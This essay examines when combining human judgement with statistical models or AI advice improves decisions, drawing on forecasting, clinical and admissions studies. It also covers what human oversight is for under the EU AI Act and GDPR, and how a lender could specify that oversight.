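Any weight on the judge's prediction between zero and twice the best weight improves on the model alone, because the error variance is a parabola with its lowest point at the best weight. The simple average, which gives the judge a weight of one half, therefore helps only if the judge's best weight is above one quarter. In the example, this requires a correlation below about .37. A weight of one quarter is safer here when the correlation is uncertain. It gives an error of 9.2 at a correlation of .3, and at .6 it does no worse than the model alone.

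A better model leaves less for the judge to add. If the model's error falls from 10 to 7 while the judge's stays at 14 and the correlation stays at .3, the best weight for the judge's prediction drops from .27 to .11. The simple average then has an error of 8.7, compared with 7 for the model alone. An organisation that averages the two predictions should therefore recheck the weights whenever it replaces the model.

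An analyst can estimate the best weight, w, from past cases by regressing the model's error (the outcome minus the model's prediction) on the judge's disagreement with the model (the judge's prediction minus the model's). The slope is the estimate of w. But small samples give poor estimates. At a correlation of .6, the standard error with 60 cases is about .11, almost as large as the true weight of .125.

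Bias is a separate problem. If a sales manager's forecasts are 8 units too high on average, a simple average of those forecasts and an unbiased model's will be 4 units too high on average. An analyst can subtract the manager's average past error first, as long as that error is stable. It may not be stable when people have a stake in the forecast. *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) cites a survey of 45 managers in a large conglomerate, in which 64 percent believed that forecasts were frequently politically motivated.

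### Half model, half manager

The best-known evidence for a simple average comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990), which covers five business forecasting situations, including one in which buyers predicted demand for fashion sold by catalogue. In all five, a combination of model and manager predicted better than either alone. Cross-validated R² was on average .09, or 16 percent, higher for the combination than for the better of the two.

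These two figures imply that the better input explained roughly 56 percent of the variance and the combination 65 percent. The unexplained variance would then fall by about a fifth, and the typical error by about a tenth. This gain is useful to a company that orders stock months ahead. However, the models were simple ones from 1990, so the result does not show that equal weights suit a much stronger model.

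Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, proposed that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information is available and whether both have it. If a manager and a model both work from last year's sales figures, an unusual month is likely to cause similar errors in both forecasts. If the manager also knows that a competitor has just closed, her errors will probably be less correlated with the model's. Her forecast may then deserve some weight even if she handles the sales figures badly.

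Armstrong and Collopy reach a similar conclusion from 47 studies of forecasting. A series of past sales already reflects past events, so they expect human knowledge to help mainly when it concerns recent or coming changes, such as a large price change for a product that has always sold at the same price, or a decision to stop marketing a product. They expect little benefit when the series results from many unbiased judgements, as market prices do.

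Several of these studies compared the mean absolute percentage error of the combined forecast with the average error of the forecasts that went into it. Lobo and Nair combined security analysts' forecasts of company earnings with statistical ones, using eight years of data on 96 firms. In Armstrong and Collopy's reanalysis, this reduced the error by 5.2 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for combining two statistical methods and only 0.6 percent for combining two groups of analysts. This fits the formula, since two groups of analysts probably make more similar mistakes than an analyst and an equation do.

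Sanders and Ritzman studied warehouse planners who forecast one day ahead and knew their products well. The combined forecasts were about 15.8 percent more accurate than the typical forecast that went into them. But for highly variable series, it was best to use the planners' forecasts alone.

These comparisons with the two predictors' average error can make combining look better than it is, because the absolute error of an average can never exceed the average of the two absolute errors. In the example with errors of 10 and 14 and a correlation of .6, the simple average has an error about 10 percent lower than the predictors' average of 12, but still higher than the model's 10. An organisation that already has the model needs to know whether the combination improves on the better predictor, which is the comparison Blattberg and Hoch made.

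### Who does the combining

The judge and the model can make separate predictions, which a formula then combines. Or the judge can look at the model's output before deciding. The second method is more common, but it often loses some of the possible gain in accuracy.

In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, a 1986 study by Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor, people extrapolated 68 monthly series from graphs or tables. Averaging judgemental and statistical forecasts was far better than combining them unsystematically by judgement. Lim and O'Connor later asked people to make a forecast, showed them a statistical one, and let them revise their own. They gave too much weight to their first forecast, even after learning how reliable the statistical forecast was and how inaccurate their own had been.

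Field evidence supports the same conclusion, although it is weaker. Bretschneider and colleagues found that American state governments with formal procedures for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than governments that weighted the forecasts subjectively. But the states with formal procedures may also have had better data or staff.

Seeing a model's output can improve a person's forecasts. In a 1985 experiment by Carbone and Gorr, 14 people forecast ten time series, then made statistical extrapolations and used them to revise their forecasts. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the originals. But improving on one's own first attempt is much easier than improving on the model. A company that only compares a person's revised forecasts with their first ones may keep someone whose involvement makes the final forecast less accurate than the model's alone.

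Economic forecasters provide a more favourable case. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared the mechanical forecasts of macroeconomic models with the same models' forecasts after people had adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions, but the forecasters tended to adjust too much. Averaging the adjusted forecast with the mechanical one can correct this, because it halves every adjustment.

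For a formula to work as intended, the judge should record a prediction before seeing the model's. Suppose she sees the model's forecast first and moves halfway towards it. A simple average of her forecast and the model's then gives three quarters of the weight to the model and one quarter to her original opinion. This may be a better weighting, but nobody chose it, and it will change whenever her trust in the model changes. Armstrong and Collopy recommend starting with equal weights and departing from them only on the basis of research, not the opinions of the experts who made the forecasts. They also advise fixing the weights in advance and recording them.

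### When people decide with AI advice

Most experiments with AI let the person make the final decision. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them, with 370 effect sizes, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but .23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval .07 to .39).

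Combining people with AI tended to improve on both when people alone did better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse in tasks that required a decision than in tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than current ones. Better systems will more often outperform the person, and those are the cases in which adding the person tended to make results worse.

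In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out exactly when combining a person's judgement with a model's prediction beats either alone for yes-or-no decisions. Each case can be written as three digits, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, for the person's initial judgement, the model's prediction and the final decision, in that order. For example, 101 means that the person was right at first, the model was wrong, and the final decision was right.

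The final decisions are more accurate than the model's if they correct more of its errors than they create. Corrections are the cases 101 and 001, and new errors are the cases 010 and 110. Comparing the final decisions with the person's first answers works in the same way. Complementarity, the case in which the combination does better than either alone, therefore requires both

P(101) + P(001) > P(010) + P(110)

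P(011) + P(001) > P(100) + P(110)

These conditions become simpler if the final decision always follows the person and the model when they agree, because the cases 001 and 110 then cannot occur. When the two disagree and the person keeps her answer, she must be right more than half the time. When she switches to the model's answer, the model must be right more than half the time.

The conditions follow from the definition of complementarity, so we can't use them to predict whether a combination will work. But they do show which half of the process has failed. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the model's, and then decided. The last column of the table comes from their published counts.

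| Task | Clinicians at first | Model | Final decision | Right when they kept their answer against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | .76 | .80 | .77 | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | .59 | .70 | .66 | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | .73 | .83 | .78 | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | .78 | .81 | .80 | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | .83 | .80 | .84 | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | .77 | .73 | .80 | 79% |
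| Spinal X-rays | .79 | .78 | .88 | 83% |

In the last three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the model alone. These were also the only studies where the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the model. In all seven studies, the model was right in more than half of the cases where clinicians switched to its answer. In the other four studies, the final decisions therefore fell short because of cases where clinicians rejected the model's answer.

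Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting its errors, but that explanation doesn't seem to fit their own counts. Across the four failures, clinicians who had been right when the model was wrong kept their answer 86 percent of the time, but those who had been wrong when the model was right also kept theirs 66 percent of the time. They lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, much like the forecasters who overweighted their own first attempts.

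In the MRI study, at least one of the clinician and the model was right in about 95 percent of the decisions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been far more accurate than either. No one can always know this, but the gap between 95 and 77 percent leaves a lot of room for improvement.

The three successes also call for some caution, because the clinicians looked at each case twice, and a second look might have corrected some errors without any model. In the spinal study, which used only 12 images, clinicians changed 10 decisions from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong even though the model had agreed with their first answer. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, whose errors may be easier or harder to notice than those of a real system. The two with real systems, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, were both successes, but two studies are too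 few to tell whether using a real system matters.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how much of the model's information is new to them. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A physician detects 70 percent of cases and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people, and an AI system does the same. If only one of them assesses a patient and raises an alarm, the patient has about a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both assess the patient and raise an alarm, and their errors are unrelated, the chance is about 83 percent.

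But if the AI system is responding to exactly the same shadow on the X-ray as the physician, its alarm adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5 percent. A physician who treats the two alarms as independent will believe it is 83 percent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study its effects mathematically. They imagine a large pool of equally informative clues about some quantity. The person has some of the clues and the AI has others, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is the inverse of error variance, so it rises with the number of clues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's clues, and τ_A the precision of the AI's. The person knows how precise each source is, but combines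 them as if they had no clues in common. Her average squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would have if the clues were separate, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, and 60 percent of the AI's clues overlap with hers. The table gives the average squared error for AI systems of increasing precision.

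| Precision of the AI | Person alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | AI alone | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | .500 | .504 | .833 | .492 |
| 1.0 | .500 | .467 | .500 | .444 |
| 1.5 | .500 | .433 | .400 | .397 |

The weakest AI makes the person perform slightly worse, although it contains some new information. With the middle one, the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The strongest AI does better alone than with the person's help.

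In general, AI advice harms such a person only if the overlap is above one half and the AI is weak:

τ_A < (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

In the example, this threshold is .4, and the AI alone becomes the best choice once its precision exceeds about 1.21. Complementarity is possible only between these two values. The range narrows as the overlap grows, and it disappears when λ reaches

½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

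which is .75 in the example. Above that, the better of the person and the AI should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues argue that automation will eventually be the best choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. If the person's and the AI's predictions were combined ideally, leaving the person out would never improve accuracy. But in the last row of the table, where the AI has 90 percent of the person's clues, combining the two perfectly reduces the error only from .400 to .397. Even a small cost for the person's time could outweigh that gain.

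The model is a simplification, and Amin and colleagues do not measure the overlap in any real profession, though they cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They also assume that the person gives the AI's precision its proper weight, whereas many of the forecasters and clinicians in the experiments trusted themselves too much. A physician might make both mistakes, ignoring the AI when it disagrees with her but becoming far too confident when it agrees.

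One remedy is to tell people which evidence the AI has used, so that they can see what is new. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss. For example, a developer could fit a model to the errors in physicians' past predictions instead of to the outcomes. This reduces the overlap, though the model would need updating as physicians change how they work.

### Sending only some cases to people

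An organisation can also let the model decide some cases and a person decide the rest. This saves the person's time, and it can improve accuracy if the two are good at different cases.

Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of 800 easy cases and 60 percent of 200 hard ones. A judge is right in 80 percent of the easy cases and 70 percent of the hard ones. The model alone gets 840 cases right and the judge alone gets 780. If the judge decides the hard cases and the model decides the rest, they get 860 right. But if the judge is right in only 55 percent of the hard cases, this split gets 830 right, which is fewer than the model gets alone.

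The cases where the model is least certain may also be hard for people, as a blurred X-ray can be for a radiologist. Before sending such cases to its judges, the organisation therefore needs to know how accurate the judges are on them and how much harm their errors do.

The groups of X-rays that several models could not tell apart are one place to look for suitable cases. The group for collapsed lungs, where radiologists still had something to add, made up 29.6 percent of the X-rays. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for fluid around the lungs and for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. For each condition, at least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizeable minority of patients, as measured by correlation with the correct answers. Results for an enlarged heart and for oedema looked similar, but the sample was too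 small to be sure.

A higher correlation does not always justify handing the decision to the judge. Letting one of the three radiologists decide the cases in the collapsed-lung group would have prevented at most one error. Her answer could still be worth using as one input to a decision, particularly where missed cases and false alarms are not equally harmful.

Sometimes the users decide for themselves which cases to use the model for. Alur and colleagues imagine one physician who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The score matters only for the patients each physician uses it on, so the best simple formula for the first physician may not be the best for the second. A hospital can't build a separate score for every physician. Alur and colleagues prove that a single score can be nearly the best available for each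 of them if they decide when to use it by simple rules that the designers have allowed for. The guarantee is weaker for a physician who hardly ever uses the score, but the score's accuracy also matters less for that physician.

### Narrowing the options

When there are many possible actions, a model can remove the bad ones and leave the final choice to a person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer game in which players tried to save as much as possible of a 100-tile forest from a wildfire. At each step the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire could spread from the others.

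An AI system trained on the game scored every burning tile from 0 for the worst available choice to 1 for the best. The player could choose only tiles whose scores were within a margin ε of the best, apart from a small random variation. With a margin of 1 the player could choose freely, and with a margin near 0 the AI in effect decided. The researchers tested many margins with 1,600 people, who each played ten games.

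Players did best with a margin of about .1. By the game's measure, which roughly counts the tiles lost to fire, they did 29.65 percent better than people who chose freely and 2.31 percent better than the AI alone. The restriction prevented the players' worst mistakes but still let them improve on some of the AI's choices. They also did not have to judge when to trust the AI, which people often get wrong when they receive advice.

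The gain over the AI was statistically significant but small, and the researchers chose the best margin from the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task, and the players were online participants, not firefighters. An experienced firefighter might gain more because she could have information the AI system lacks, such as how the wind behaves in a particular valley.

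The main danger of narrowing the options is that it can stop the firefighter from acting on that knowledge. If a road is blocked and the AI has removed the only sensible action, the firefighter cannot choose it. A real system would need to let the firefighter reach the hidden options, perhaps after giving a reason, as with an override.

For a yes-or-no decision, narrowing the options is the same as dividing the cases between the model and the person. If the system leaves one option, the model has decided, and if it leaves both, the person decides alone. The method offers something new only when there are at least three options, as when a physician chooses among several treatments or an editor among many submissions. The organisation can test different margins and keep the one that works best. If the test includes the two extremes, where the model or the person decides alone, and has enough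 cases to measure the results accurately, the chosen margin should do at least as well as either extreme.

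## Deciding what human oversight is for

An organisation may want a person to supervise a model even if the person doesn't improve its predictions. The person may be there to catch errors in individual cases, choose the goal, notice when conditions have changed, answer to the people affected, or bear responsibility for the result. Each of these jobs needs different information and authority, but a rule that requires only "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which one the person has.

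### Five reasons for keeping a person

Evidence on accuracy is most relevant when the purpose of oversight is to catch errors. The overseer has to correct more errors than she creates, which usually requires facts the model lacks, time to consider them and permission to act. She also has to see the cases the model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues describe outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. A doctor who checked every alert perfectly could have dismissed the false alarms, but checking alerts would not have led her to the two thirds of sepsis patients the system missed. To catch those cases, an overseer has to examine at least a sample of the patients without alerts.

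Accuracy figures can't settle which goal to choose, because they don't measure how bad each kind of error is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a risk threshold a normative matter, and the same is true of the choice between measures of fairness. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a tool flags 80 percent of those who will reoffend and 20 percent of those who won't. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 400 of them and 100 others, so a flag is right 80 percent of the time. In the second group, 200 will reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and 160 others, so a flag is right only half the time. In general, when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't have both the same error rates and equally reliable flags in each group.

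Whoever chooses the threshold needs to know the consequences of several options and have the authority to set policy. A reviewer handling one file usually has neither that knowledge nor that authority. If each reviewer chooses a threshold separately, similar people will also be treated differently.

An overseer needs to know where a model's data come from to notice that the world has changed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a university whose tool for scoring applicants relied heavily on standardised tests. The tool became ineffective when tests became optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. An admissions officer could have foreseen this on the day of the announcement, before there were any new outcomes to measure. Slower changes are harder to see from individual cases. If a model's error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, someone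 who handles 20 cases a week will see only about one more error a week. The overseer therefore needs recent figures on the model's overall accuracy as well as individual case files.

Answering to the people affected means explaining the decision, hearing their reply and changing the decision if the reply is good. A rejected borrower may point out that a debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name. Somebody has to be able to hear this and correct the record, however accurate the lender's model is on average. An employee who can only read out the score cannot help her, even if he is an excellent forecaster.

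Accuracy also doesn't determine who should bear responsibility. It is fair to blame people only for what they could have prevented. A reviewer who must approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload. Lee and colleagues cite research by Jolly and others that links unethical behaviour and shifting responsibility elsewhere to working with algorithms that restrict people's autonomy. Making a named person responsible for a decision may achieve little if that person has no real control over it.

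### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

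- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

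Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no test of whether overseers catch errors. Its warning about automation bias is weak protection, because a doctor who knows about the bias may still miss the system's mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act divides responsibility for countering the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

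The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the act defines, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an employer that wants to compare predictions with job performance after a year, and the logs need not include the reviewer's own prediction.

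These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

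Some of the formulas in this literature may fall outside the act. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and this exclusion probably covers an equally weighted sum but not a set of boosted trees.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exclusion and already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

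Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might be tempted to add a reviewer who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made a similar workaround harder, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change. That draft was one stage of the negotiations, so anyone designing a process around Article 22 should check whether an amendment has since passed.

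### Evidence on automation bias

People with automation bias fail to notice a system's error even though they have the information to detect it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In the same experiment, having a monitor made people more willing to use the automated system but reduced its accuracy.

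This is consistent with the evidence that people overrule models too often, because the same reviewer can accept a model's errors and override it when it is right. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides it in 10 of those cases and in 90 where it is right. She has overridden it as often as it erred, but she has missed 90 of its errors and created 90 new ones. The number of overrides alone therefore can't show whether she relies on the model too much.

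Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, for example, a sentencing tool had less influence on judges over time. This is good evidence against growing deference but weaker evidence against automation bias in individual cases, because a judge who uses a tool less may still follow it when it is wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested whether an applicant's outcome in the 2022 admissions cycle of a highly selective American university depended on which of two equally defensible models had scored the application. Both models were boosted trees that predicted whether the university would admit the applicant. One was trained on the 2020–21 cycle, and the other on that cycle and the one before. Their AUCs on past applicants were .87 and .88, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73 percent of the 19,545 new applicants.

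For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show. Admissions officers saw the score beside the rest of the application without knowing which model it came from. It was supposed to help them decide which applications needed early attention, and no cut-off admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

If the officers had simply followed the scores, applicants would have done better when shown with the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted 4.4 percent of those shown with the higher score and 4.0 percent of those shown with the lower. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the choice of model swayed decisions. But an increase of 1.1 points, the top of that interval, would improve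 an applicant's chances by more than a quarter, because the admission rate is only 4 percent.

The published breakdown by size of disagreement also seems to contain an error. For applicants whom the first model scored higher, the reported effects have the opposite signs to those implied by the accompanying admission rates. The following table combines those rates directly.

| Difference between the two scores | Applicants | Admission rate, lower score shown | Admission rate, higher score shown |
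|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Where the scores differed by at least two steps, the university admitted about 4.2 percent of applicants shown with the higher score and 3.1 percent of those shown with the lower. If the scores had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than one time in a hundred. However, this is the author's calculation, with the two-step cutoff chosen after seeing the results, and the effect reverses where the scores differed by five. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent effect among applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The experiment makes strong deference to the scores unlikely but does not rule out a moderate influence.

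Even if the scores had no influence on the officers, that would not show that the officers were good overseers. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have given the scores little weight, or used them but discounted small differences. The experiment has no measure of which applicants the university ought to have admitted, so it can't show whether the officers corrected mistakes. Both models were also trained on the university's earlier decisions, so a mistake in its admissions policy would have affected the scores too.

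### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examines 41 such policies. Green finds that they assume people can do the oversight expected of them, which he thinks the evidence contradicts. He concludes that the promise of human review therefore makes flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing their underlying problems.

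Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to support its proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Defenders of human review can reply that some staff do correct algorithms. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the same county by Cheng and others, who found that the gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20 percent under the algorithm alone, but workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. Lee and colleagues also cite Schechtman and others, who estimate that student advisers at Georgia State University plausibly used information from outside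 the algorithm to target about two thirds of their interventions.

A smaller racial gap does not prove that the workers identified children in danger more accurately. Discretion can also widen such gaps. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to replace a recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

The successes count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they are compatible with Green's remedy because they are the kind of local evidence he wants an agency to produce. An agency in another county can't assume its own staff will do as well, particularly if they have less information or time.

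Green's remedy needs a fair comparison with what would happen without the algorithm. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" from Johnson and Zhang for the manual rules an organisation would otherwise use. For bail, the alternative is the judge's discretion. California's voters rejected a proposal to replace cash bail with risk assessments after advocacy groups warned that the assessments could be inaccurate and biased. This was the sort of democratic review Green favours, but it left cash bail in place. An agency that must produce evidence for a new algorithm should produce the same evidence about its existing procedure.

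### Formulas, hearings and fairness

Dawes thought that formulas were ethically better as well as more accurate. At a fair in Los Angeles, he overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her based on "mere numbers", without an interview. She asked how they could possibly tell what she was like. Dawes thought that they couldn't, and that an interview would not have helped. A grade average represents three and a half years of work, and he considered it conceited and unethical to believe, without evidence, that half an hour of conversation would lead to a better or fairer decision.

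He also worried about exceptions. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score. It might have found an equally impressive talent in the rejected applicant if it had looked.

An open formula also gives people a policy they can examine and dispute. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a fellowship committee at Oregon use a points system to divide funding cuts among departments. The reply was "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that cuts based on intuition were politically and ethically impossible.

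People's explanations of their own decisions may be less informative than a formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to consider many factors when they set bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. But a formula has this advantage only if it is open to inspection. The company behind COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, publishes little about how the tool works.

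An individual hearing can be justified even if it doesn't improve prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should also be subject to such decisions. A machine can't be in that position. A hearing also lets people challenge the facts or the rule, and leaves room for aims other than prediction, such as mercy towards a young offender. Lee and colleagues cite an argument by Angelina Wang and others that decisions based on predictive optimisation are presumptively illegitimate, partly because they are hard to contest, often predict the wrong thing and are open to gaming. Publishing the weights doesn't solve any of these problems by itself, and may make gaming easier.

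Dawes's evidence is a good argument against using interviews to improve the forecast, but not against hearing an applicant who wants to correct her file or thinks the rule is unjust. However, hearings can be unfair too, because they favour people who speak well or know they can ask for one.

In admissions or lending, an organisation can give both sides much of what they want by applying one published formula to everyone, then letting anyone contest a recorded fact or the use of a variable. If an objection to a variable is sound, the organisation should change the formula and rescore everyone affected, including those who did not complain. This protects the unexamined applicants Dawes worried about. For criminal sentences, which also serve aims such as punishment and mercy, the hearing should come before the decision.

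### How to specify the oversight

A lender that uses a model to assess loan applications could set up its oversight as follows:

1. Name each purpose and who will serve it. A credit committee might choose the threshold, an analyst watch for changes, and a loan officer hear appeals.
2. Give each of them information the model lacks. The loan officer needs the borrower's documents and explanation. The analyst needs recent default rates and early notice of changes to the application form.
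3. Set a measurable test for each purpose before the system goes into use.
4. Audit the people and the model by the same standards.
5. Decide who may change the variables, weights and threshold, who may stop the system, and what evidence they need.

A single accuracy figure can't test all the purposes. The lender might use these tests:

| Purpose | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | Errors corrected minus errors created, weighted by the harm they do |
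| Choosing the goal | Whether the committee compared several thresholds and recorded its reasons |
| Noticing change | Time between a change in the data and a warning |
| Answering to people | Share of proven mistakes in the records that staff corrected, and how long it took |
| Bearing responsibility | Whether the named person had the time, information and power to prevent the harm |

Real errors may be too rare for the first test. If a model is wrong in 1 percent of cases, 1,000 reviews will include only about ten errors. A reviewer who catches five has a catch rate of 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent. The lender could instead plant 100 applications with known mistakes among the real ones. If the reviewer caught 50 of those, the interval would be about 40 to 60 percent. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and someone must remove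 them before the lender acts on them. The lender must also count the correct outputs she changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The design of the admissions experiment is useful when there is no agreed right answer. An organisation can randomly show reviewers a score from one of two equally good models and see whether their decisions follow the score. It can also give the same file to two reviewers separately. If their decisions often differ, the human part of the process is arbitrary in the same way as a score that depends on which model produced it.

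People who can stop a system also need a rule for when to do so. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. An obvious error is a good reason to investigate a model, but the decision to abandon it should depend on whether the alternative makes fewer or less harmful errors.

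In an emergency, such as a failed data feed that makes every applicant's income appear as zero, any loan officer should be able to suspend the system at once. Changing a variable can wait for a test on past cases, and changing the threshold should go back to the credit committee. The lender also has to decide in advance how staff will handle applications while the system is off, because otherwise they may fall back on untested, unaided judgement.
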